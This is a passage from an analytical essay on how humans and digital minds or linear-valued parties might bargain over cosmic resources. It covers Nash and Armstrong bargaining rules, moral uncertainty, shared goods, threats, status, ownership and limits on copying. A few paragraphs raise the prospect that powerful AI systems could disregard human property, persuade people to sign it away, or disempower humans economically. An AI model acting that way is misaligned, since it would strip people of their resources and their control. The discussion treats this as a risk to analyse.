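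A commenter on the post suggests a bet on the size of the universe, which also works between a logarithmic and a linear party. Suppose each owns half of the endowment, which is equally likely to be 10^15 or 10^35 times humanity's need. Humans, the logarithmic party, could take all of the small endowment in return for cutting their share of the large one from 50% to 40%. They gain 0.69 units of welfare if the endowment is small and lose 0.22 if it is large. The linear party risks losing half of 10^15 for an equal chance of gaining a tenth of 10^35, which is 2 × 10^19 times as much.

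Trade is also possible when the sides want different things. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that groups may prefer different kinds of star system or different places, and that some will be less patient than others. In their main example, one group turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while total utilitarians use all the other galaxies, and both get close to the best future they could imagine.

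### The slug and the galaxy

Under Nash's rule, power affects the outcome only through the fallback and any weights we add. Armstrong's blog post *Gains from trade* proposes a rule that makes power more explicit. In its example, a slug that owns perhaps one leaf meets a galactic republic. If we scaled the slug's and the republic's preferences to the same range and added them up, a sizeable part of the galaxy's production would go to pleasing the slug.

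Armstrong's rule sets each party's utility to zero at the fallback and to one at the point where it would control everything the other side controls. The parties then maximise the sum of these utilities. Controlling the slug is worth one leaf to the republic, while controlling the republic is worth a galaxy to the slug. The republic's utility per leaf therefore becomes enormous and the slug's becomes tiny, so the republic gets almost everything it wants.

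Commenters soon found cases in which the rule behaves badly:

- Alice and Bob each own one unit of resources. Alice values resources linearly, while Bob gets only a ninth as much from each unit beyond his first and nothing beyond 1.9 units. Bob ends up with 1.9 of the 2 units.
- Alice and Carol both have linear utility, and Alice owns very slightly more. Alice gets everything. If Carol had owned very slightly more, Carol would have got everything.
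- Alice should therefore refuse a gift that makes both of them richer if it would leave Carol slightly ahead.

Bob does well because he has little to gain. Controlling Alice's unit is worth only 0.1 to him, and the rule scales that up to one. Humans benefit in the same way. If humans and a linear party each securely own half of the endowment, the rule gives humans about 72% of it, whatever its size. The two sides have nothing to trade, yet the rule takes almost half of the linear party's property and gives it to humans, who have less use for it.

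Armstrong accepts that a party can lose from a deal, arguing that parties who don't know whom they will meet should expect to gain more from other deals than they lose. One commenter replied that most parties have a fair idea of where they stand, so this argument won't persuade those who expect to lose. Developers could also build digital minds to suit the bargaining rule, giving them diminishing returns under Armstrong's rule or linear preferences under Nash's.

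### Rival moral theories in one person's head

Bargaining theory can also help one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, such as someone deciding between a person-affecting view, on which value is logarithmic, and the total view, on which it is linear. As Shulman and Bostrom noted, the usual method of weighting each view by its probability lets the total view determine the choice even when that view seems unlikely.

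Bostrom (2009) proposed a parliament of moral views, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. He called this "a kind of metaphor" and thought it roughly right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, made one version precise by treating the theories as parties to a Nash bargain, with their probabilities as bargaining weights. The formula with a and b gives these results for the two theories here.

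| Probability of the logarithmic view | Share for existing humans, R = 10^15 | Share for existing humans, R = 10^35 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21% | 10% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 0.38% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.01% |

Even someone who is 99% sure of the total view would set aside about 0.01% of all reachable stars for existing humans. This gives policy C a justification that doesn't depend on how human welfare is weighted against digital welfare. It also limits the influence of a theory that prevails under the usual method only because it implies enormous stakes.

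Other versions use the probabilities differently. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) gives each theory a share of a person's resources in proportion to the person's confidence in it, and the theories then trade. The logarithmic view would start with 1% instead of bargaining for 0.04%. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) favours a parliament in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so a faction with 1% of the delegates has a 1% chance of deciding everything. If the two factions bargained by Nash's rule with that lottery as their fallback, existing humans would get 0.037% of the smaller endowment, almost the same as in the table.

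Bargaining has its own weaknesses. When there are only two options, the outcome doesn't reflect how much more is at stake for one theory than for the other, because the theories have nothing to trade. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also noticed that the result depends on whether the theories bargain over all of a person's future decisions together or one at a time. Bargaining over them all together allows more trades, but nobody could do it in practice.

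Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that the usual method was better than bargaining, although bargaining was less prone to letting an unlikely theory dictate decisions. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), is more favourable to bargaining. It finds that bargaining does much of what people hoped a parliament would do, but that the usual method does too if we first put the theories on a common scale. It leaves open which method is better.

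Two groups of people can also hold different moral views and actually bargain with each other. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a future shared by deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems, and animal welfarists. It calculates the Nash bargaining solution when power is split 50–50 and when it is split 80–20.

### Humans with linear aims of their own

The results so far assume that humans want only a good life for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very rich people to spend most of their extra wealth on whatever loses value most slowly as they buy more of it. Altruism is an obvious candidate, since saving two lives is about twice as good as saving one. But selfish aims can also be linear. People might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect as many galaxies as possible, or want more monuments than a rival has.

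Giving by today's very rich is only weak evidence for a shift towards altruism. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

A small share can look much worse if humans also have linear aims. Suppose that using the entire endowment for a linear aim would be worth as much to humans as the 34.5 units they could get for themselves from the smaller endowment. The 0.01% share would then give them 37% of everything they want instead of 73%. As before, total utilitarians are an exception, because the digital minds' share also serves their aim.

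The timing of the bargain also matters when people have mixed aims. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that people who bargain while they are still poor may get most of what they want from goods that quickly add less value as people get more of them. Once they are rich, only their linear wishes are left, and those take a lot of resources to satisfy. Suppose that linear aims would add 10 units if humans had the whole smaller endowment, and proportionally less if they had less. The table gives humans' total share under Nash's rule, first if both sides start from nothing and then if each side already owns 1% of the endowment and they bargain over the other 98%.

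| What humans want | Starting from nothing | Each side already owns 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic welfare only | 3.1% | 24% |
| Logarithmic welfare and linear aims | 4.3% | 39% |

Much of the increase in the share comes from security alone. A side that already owns 1% of a star has little to fear from a breakdown in negotiations, so it can hold out for more. Linear aims raise the share further. A linear party would therefore want an early deal, while humans would want to wait if they were confident of having something secure by then.

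MacAskill and Moorhouse are much less optimistic about deals between two parties with linear welfare. If each wants to use every watt in its own way, a compromise can hardly do better than letting each use half. Parties with similar views may even have less to trade than parties with different ones. Two people who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods can't share a galaxy, but either of them might make a deal with an environmentalist.

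A small group might still be able to get what it wants from sides like these if the same use of resources would nearly satisfy both. Someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who have both. But Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) calculates that even a perfect hybrid can only double what each of two equal-sized linear parties gets. A hundredfold gain would require a single use of resources that is nearly ideal for 100 different sets of values.

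### Goods that many people value a little

That essay proposes a kind of deal that works better for linear parties. Imagine a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as happy civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. Without a deal, they all choose simulations. If they all agree to switch, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of the shared good, which is 1,000 times better by their own standards.

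A second example adds ordinary consumption. Ten billion people have $100 trillion in total, and each has the utility function

u = √x + 0.025·y + (5 × 10^-12)·g

Here x is what a person spends on basic goods, y is what they spend on simulations of themselves, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good.

| | Basic goods | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
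| Equal wealth, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal wealth, coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Without coordination, each person spends $400 on basic goods and $9,600 on simulations, for a utility of 260. With coordination, when each person contributes a dollar, $10 billion goes into the shared good. This adds 0.05 to each person's utility, twice as much as a dollar spent on simulations. Each person then cuts spending on basic goods to $100 and puts the other $9,900 into the shared good, which raises everyone's utility to 505. Contributing to the shared good is worthwhile only if more than five billion people take part, because each person values a dollar of simulations five billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good.

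Getting everyone to contribute is difficult, because each person would rather keep their simulations while the others fund the shared good. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would fail if one person refused. If only 90% of people need to sign, each person is tempted to hold out and hope that enough others will. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore thinks that governments with the power to tax are the best solution so far.

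The result also depends on the utility function. If people spend a fixed fraction of their income on shared goods regardless of how much good the money does, as they roughly seem to do today, coordination doesn't change how much they spend. Under some utility functions with diminishing returns, a single ruler spends more on the shared good than a large number of people would, because one person's selfish wants are satisfied sooner.

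If humans did coordinate in this way, 99% of their wealth would go to a linear good, so they would value their share almost linearly. Nash's rule would then give them close to half of the endowment instead of 3%. A linear party should prefer to bargain with humans who want only good lives for themselves, unless it also cares about the shared good. The two sides would then have much less to disagree about.

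### Threats

Nash simplified his problem by assuming that neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Threats violate this assumption. A side that can make the other's fallback worse gets a better deal without offering anything.

Suppose the linear party could credibly threaten humans with an outcome worth −100 units if they refused a deal. Nash's rule would then cut the human share of the smaller endowment from 3.1% to 0.8%. If instead humans could threaten to produce something that the linear party finds as bad as the whole endowment is good, their share would rise to 6.1%. Neither threat increases the total to be divided.

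MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob pays her. Whether or not he pays, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to those who make them.

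Threats that are carried out could do more damage than threats the target gives in to. On views that count bads much more heavily than goods, or that add up goods and bads separately under a ceiling, spending a small fraction of the endowment on carrying out threats could cancel most of the value of the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think it worth giving up a good deal to prevent such threats. They aren't sure that a legal system that reliably prevented them would be stable, or that everyone would agree to it. They say they haven't studied the problem in depth, and that little has been published on it, partly because publicity could make threats more likely.

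## What a small share leaves out: standing, power and security

If the Sun's output is divided under policy C, humans get 73% of the welfare they would get from all of it, counting only what they can do with their own share of the energy. But people with much less than others may also lose rank and influence, and could eventually lose the share itself.

### Rank and rare things

Some goods depend on having more than other people. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of the pleasure people take in status, which stays scarce however rich everyone becomes. We can represent it by adding a second term to logarithmic welfare:

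w = ln(x/x0) + k · ln(x/y)

Here x is what a person has, x0 is that person's zero point, y is what their neighbour has, and k is how much the comparison with the neighbour matters. The second term is zero when the two have the same amount, and −0.69k when the person has half as much as the neighbour.

Suppose there are as many digital minds as humans, and each group divides its share equally. If humans have everything, nobody is richer than they are, so the second term is zero. Under policy C, each digital mind has about 10,000 times as much as each human, so humans who compare themselves with digital minds lose 9.2k. The table shows the value of policy C to these humans as a fraction of the value of having everything.

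| Weight on comparison (k) | Compared with other humans, R = 10^15 | Compared with digital minds, R = 10^15 | Compared with digital minds, R = 10^35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 89% |
| 1 | 73% | 47% | 77% |
| 2 | 73% | 20% | 66% |
| 3 | 73% | Below zero | 54% |

If k is 3, people with the smaller endowment would be worse off than someone who uses today's average amount of power and lives among equals, despite having four billion times as much power. A larger endowment raises the first term but does not change the second, so k would have to be almost 8 to cancel the value of 0.01% of all reachable stars. A larger share reduces the loss. Going from 0.01% to 10% adds 6.9 units through the first term and another 7 × k through the second, so people who care about rank have much more reason to ask for 10%.

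Nobody has measured k for gaps this large. The surveys that found rising satisfaction in growing economies suggest that people don't care only about their position, but the surveys can't rule out a k of 1 or 2 when the other party has 10,000 times as much.

People may also compare themselves mainly with those around them. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), Ben Thompson recalls that his first flight, at about ten, gave him some status in small-town Wisconsin because many of his friends had never flown. He blames social media for widening the group people compare themselves with, and expects distance to narrow it again if the rich move to other galaxies. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), Scott Alexander imagines rich and poor settling on different planets, so that the average person never meets anyone of a different wealth level.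 In the later *Open Thread 415*, he concedes that a neighbour with "a 20% bigger moon" might still bother some people. By the formula above, that neighbour lowers their welfare by only 0.18k units.

Distance won't protect people's standing if digital minds live among us. Shulman and Bostrom expect that some could work as administrators, advisers and personal assistants, and that people might have closer ties to them than to strangers abroad. But their designers could leave out the desire for status. Humans could then hold the highest ranks and titles, which the digital minds wouldn't want.

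Unique places and objects are harder to share. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect the very rich to bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, and Alexander expects the same for land on Earth and old works of art. If every buyer spends the same fraction of their wealth on such things, a party with 0.01% of the wealth gets 0.01% of them, however large the endowment is. An agreement could avoid this by including the Earth in the human share, though humans would still have to compete with each other for the best beach. Including the Earth would add little to that share, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

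### Who would own the human share

The 73% figure also assumes that every human gets an equal share, or at least keeps the same fraction of whatever humanity gets. Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, think ownership could become far more concentrated. Today, machines need workers, so when the rich accumulate more machines, wages rise and the return on each machine falls. This has kept capital owners' share of income between about 20% and 40% in developed countries. Once machines can do all the work, that share approaches 100%.

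The richest 1% of Americans already own 54% of the public shares held by households, and the poorest half own 1%. The rich also tend to save more and can invest in private companies that most people can't. Trammell and Patel conclude that, without a steep and probably global tax on capital, almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest when full automation arrived and saved the most afterward.

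Alexander thinks this matters less than it seems. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he suggests that even if a few people captured nearly everything, the worst case for everyone else would be owning a terraformed moon in some donor's galaxy. He later calculates more carefully that $25,000 in shares would become $2.5 million if the economy grew 100-fold. People without savings could stay as well off as they are now if 1% of wealth were redistributed after 100-fold growth, or 0.0001% after million-fold growth. For comparison, Americans currently redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which Alexander had answered earlier, calculates that 1% of American billionaires' wealth could give $500,000 to everyone on Earth after about 16 doublings.

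These sums set a much lower standard than Shulman and Bostrom's 90%. With logarithmic welfare, someone who stays at today's level while the economy grows a million-fold misses the 13.8 units of welfare that an equal share of the growth would have given them.

The more serious danger is that some people get nothing. Suppose four billion people own no capital and can't earn a wage. Raising them all to 1,000 times the zero point would take only five billionths of a 0.01% share of the Sun's output, but somebody would have to decide to provide it. *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, points out that people with no labour to sell and no leverage would depend on charity from governments or private donors.

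Its author would happily accept a future in which other people own galaxies and he has 1,000 times his present wealth and doesn't age. He cites a recent meta-analysis in *Nature* that found inequality doesn't equate to poor wellbeing or mental health, but that evidence comes from societies far more equal than this future would be. He takes the political objection more seriously, because enough wealth gives its owners power.

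*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026) objects that extra resources provide years of life as well as luxuries. Someone with one galaxy could run out of usable energy roughly 1,000 times sooner than someone with 1,000 galaxies. The logarithm then understates the poorer person's loss, as it does with longer lives generally, unless something other than energy limits how long they can live.

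### Keeping a small share

All of this assumes that humans still own something. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property rights depend on someone with enough power to enforce them. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. A group of powerful AI systems might respect one another's property because they would lose too much by fighting, but have no reason to respect ours. Even an AI that obeyed the law could probably persuade people to sign their property away.

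Alexander replied in the comments that he considers surviving property rights one of many possible outcomes. AI systems might keep following their developers' published rules, which require them to obey the law, and the officials and executives in charge would mostly be rich people who want to preserve the existing order. Ownership could survive the transition for these reasons, though this depends on getting AI systems to follow such rules reliably.

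Humans could also lose their share legally. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) predicts that this will happen by default in a competitive AI economy, even if humans start out owning all the capital and the rule of law holds. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay summarises the reasons: rapid change creates new kinds of capital, investors can't buy a little of everything, and AI systems will know better than humans what is worth buying.

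A slow loss of share matters a great deal if welfare is logarithmic. Suppose the human share shrinks by 1% a year because humans invest badly or sell a little to pay for what they want. Each person loses one unit of welfare per century. If the share starts at 0.01%, they reach the zero point after about 2,500 years with the smaller endowment and 7,100 years with the larger. A starting share of 10% would delay this by only 690 years, so stopping the decline is worth far more than a larger initial share.

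Logarithmic welfare gives humans one advantage. Trammell and Patel cite the Kelly rule for maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who roughly follow this rule almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. Someone whose welfare is the logarithm of their wealth would invest this way anyway, whereas someone with linear welfare would take bigger risks and probably lose everything. But people who want to enjoy their share will save less than digital minds that reinvest everything.

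*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* proposes making shares of space resources impossible to sell, pledge or lease for long periods. It compares free sale with Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. A ban would prevent that, but it would also block deals that benefit both sides, such as a bet on the size of the endowment.

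A small, secure share may therefore be better than a much larger one that could be lost. If losing the share means death, and death counts as zero welfare, humans should prefer a secure 0.01% of the Sun's output to 10% whenever the larger share carries more than a 21% risk of being lost. For the same shares of the output of all reachable stars, the threshold is about 9%.

People need some source of power to be secure. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even democracies could become autocratic once governments no longer need human workers or soldiers. Trammell and Patel reply that people can also have power through their ability to destroy things. They hope that societies can preserve enough of this power, widely spread, for people to demand a say in laws and in how resources are divided. The same commenter objects that biological weapons threaten humans much more than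 they threaten a state that runs on machines. If they did threaten such a state, it would have a reason to keep fewer humans or control them more closely.

### Votes and payments when minds can be copied

Shulman and Bostrom say it is easier to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do well than to find an arrangement that lasts when digital minds outnumber humans and think faster. Ordinary democratic rules would make this harder, because a digital majority could change the tax system and property law. If the smaller endowment ran as many 20-watt minds as it could, there would be five quadrillion digital votes for every human one. Equal payments fail too, because they eventually fall below what a human needs to survive.

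They propose limiting copying, and they test whether this is fair by asking what we would do if humans could reproduce as easily. If people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, governments would probably issue permits or require parents to post a bond large enough to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves before an election, the law might make them share one vote with their copies. Alexander reaches a similar conclusion about humans with artificial wombs and robot nannies, since a basic income can't be sustained if one person may have a million children at public expense.

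A bond can still allow all of the 99.99% to be used. It lets a parent create as many minds as the parent's own resources can run, but none that others must support. A total utilitarian could accept that rule and would object only to a fixed limit on the number of minds.

Someone could get around vote-sharing by creating new minds that are not copies but reliably want whatever their creator wants. Commenters on *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* raised this problem for its proposal to hand out space resources in several rounds. Its author replied that a person's clones could count as one entity, and that forcing other descendants to share their creator's aims would raise serious human rights concerns. Applied consistently, that principle would also restrict what humans may do to make digital minds loyal to them.

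### Minds designed to agree

Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that have good lives, want to protect the arrangement and pass this commitment on to the minds they design. If these minds want humans to flourish, and if satisfying their preferences makes their lives go better, part of the human share would benefit them as well.

Designing a digital mind to respect humans can be compared to parents genetically engineering their children to want what the parents want. Many people think this is wrong even if the child grows up happy, because the parents control the child's desires without involving the child's judgement. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences. Parents can leave a child's desires to chance, but a programmer has to choose some objective for a digital mind, so there may be no neutral default. An engineered child might also have deeper desires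 that conflict with the ones its parents chose, and suffer guilt or frustration. Designers could perhaps avoid this in a digital mind by making its desires consistent, or by giving respect for humans only a small place among them.

These replies show more convincingly that the minds need not suffer than that their agreement justifies the division. A designer could create minds that gladly accept nothing as easily as minds that gladly accept 99.99% of the resources, so if agreement alone made a division fair, both divisions would be fair. We would need some other reason to think the arrangement reasonable, and Shulman and Bostrom offer one when they defend it as a practical compromise between people who are unsure which moral theory is right. They don't claim to have settled the objection.

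The commitment also has to survive many redesigns. If each new generation has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing it for good, the chance that it survives 1,000 generations is 37%. Developers who replaced their models every month would go through 1,000 generations in 83 years. Mutual checks between minds of different designs could lower the risk, and a majority that keeps the commitment can tolerate some defectors as long as limits on copying stop them from outgrowing everyone else.

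### What each side may claim

On many rights-based moral views, giving away your own property is generous but optional, and taking someone else's to give to someone who would benefit more is wrong. On these views, humans who owned the whole endowment would be allowed to keep it, even if digital minds would benefit far more from it.

However, past work or saving gives people a much weaker claim to things that no one produced, such as the stars. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at about 5% of world income today, and expect that share to approach 100% only when people have filled the world with solar panels and robot factories. At the scale of the Sun's output, almost everything to be divided would therefore be something that no one produced. If work did create a claim, digital minds would have a stronger one than humans, since they would do most of the work. Humans could answer that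 they built the first digital minds.

Shulman and Bostrom consider other grounds for a special human share. Some theories define fair terms as those the parties would agree to given their relative power, so humans might be entitled to a great deal while they are the stronger side and to little later. Others allow a community to favour its own members, as states do when they spend more on citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to defend racial oppression and the abuse of animals. They are more comfortable comparing humans with minorities whom societies protect at some expense, such as elderly people, disabled people and the British royal family.

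Digital minds could also have moral claims that welfare per watt does not capture. Shulman and Bostrom hold that a faithful digital copy of a person has the same claim to protection as the original. The copy may have an extra claim if its operator plans to delete it after a day when it could have lived for centuries, because dying so early would be a great loss and perhaps an injustice. Very different minds may be owed different things, but Shulman and Bostrom reject today's treatment of animals as a model for any of them.

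If everyone has an equal claim, the share humans get depends on when the division takes place. They get everything if it happens before any digital minds exist, but only one part in five quadrillion if it happens once the smaller endowment is full of them. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* suggests dividing space within 1,000 light years now and leaving each further shell for a later round. The first round would cover less than one part in 10^21 of the affectable universe, so later generations would decide how to divide almost all of it. Whoever had the most descendants by then would have a strong advantage unless the rules also limited copying.
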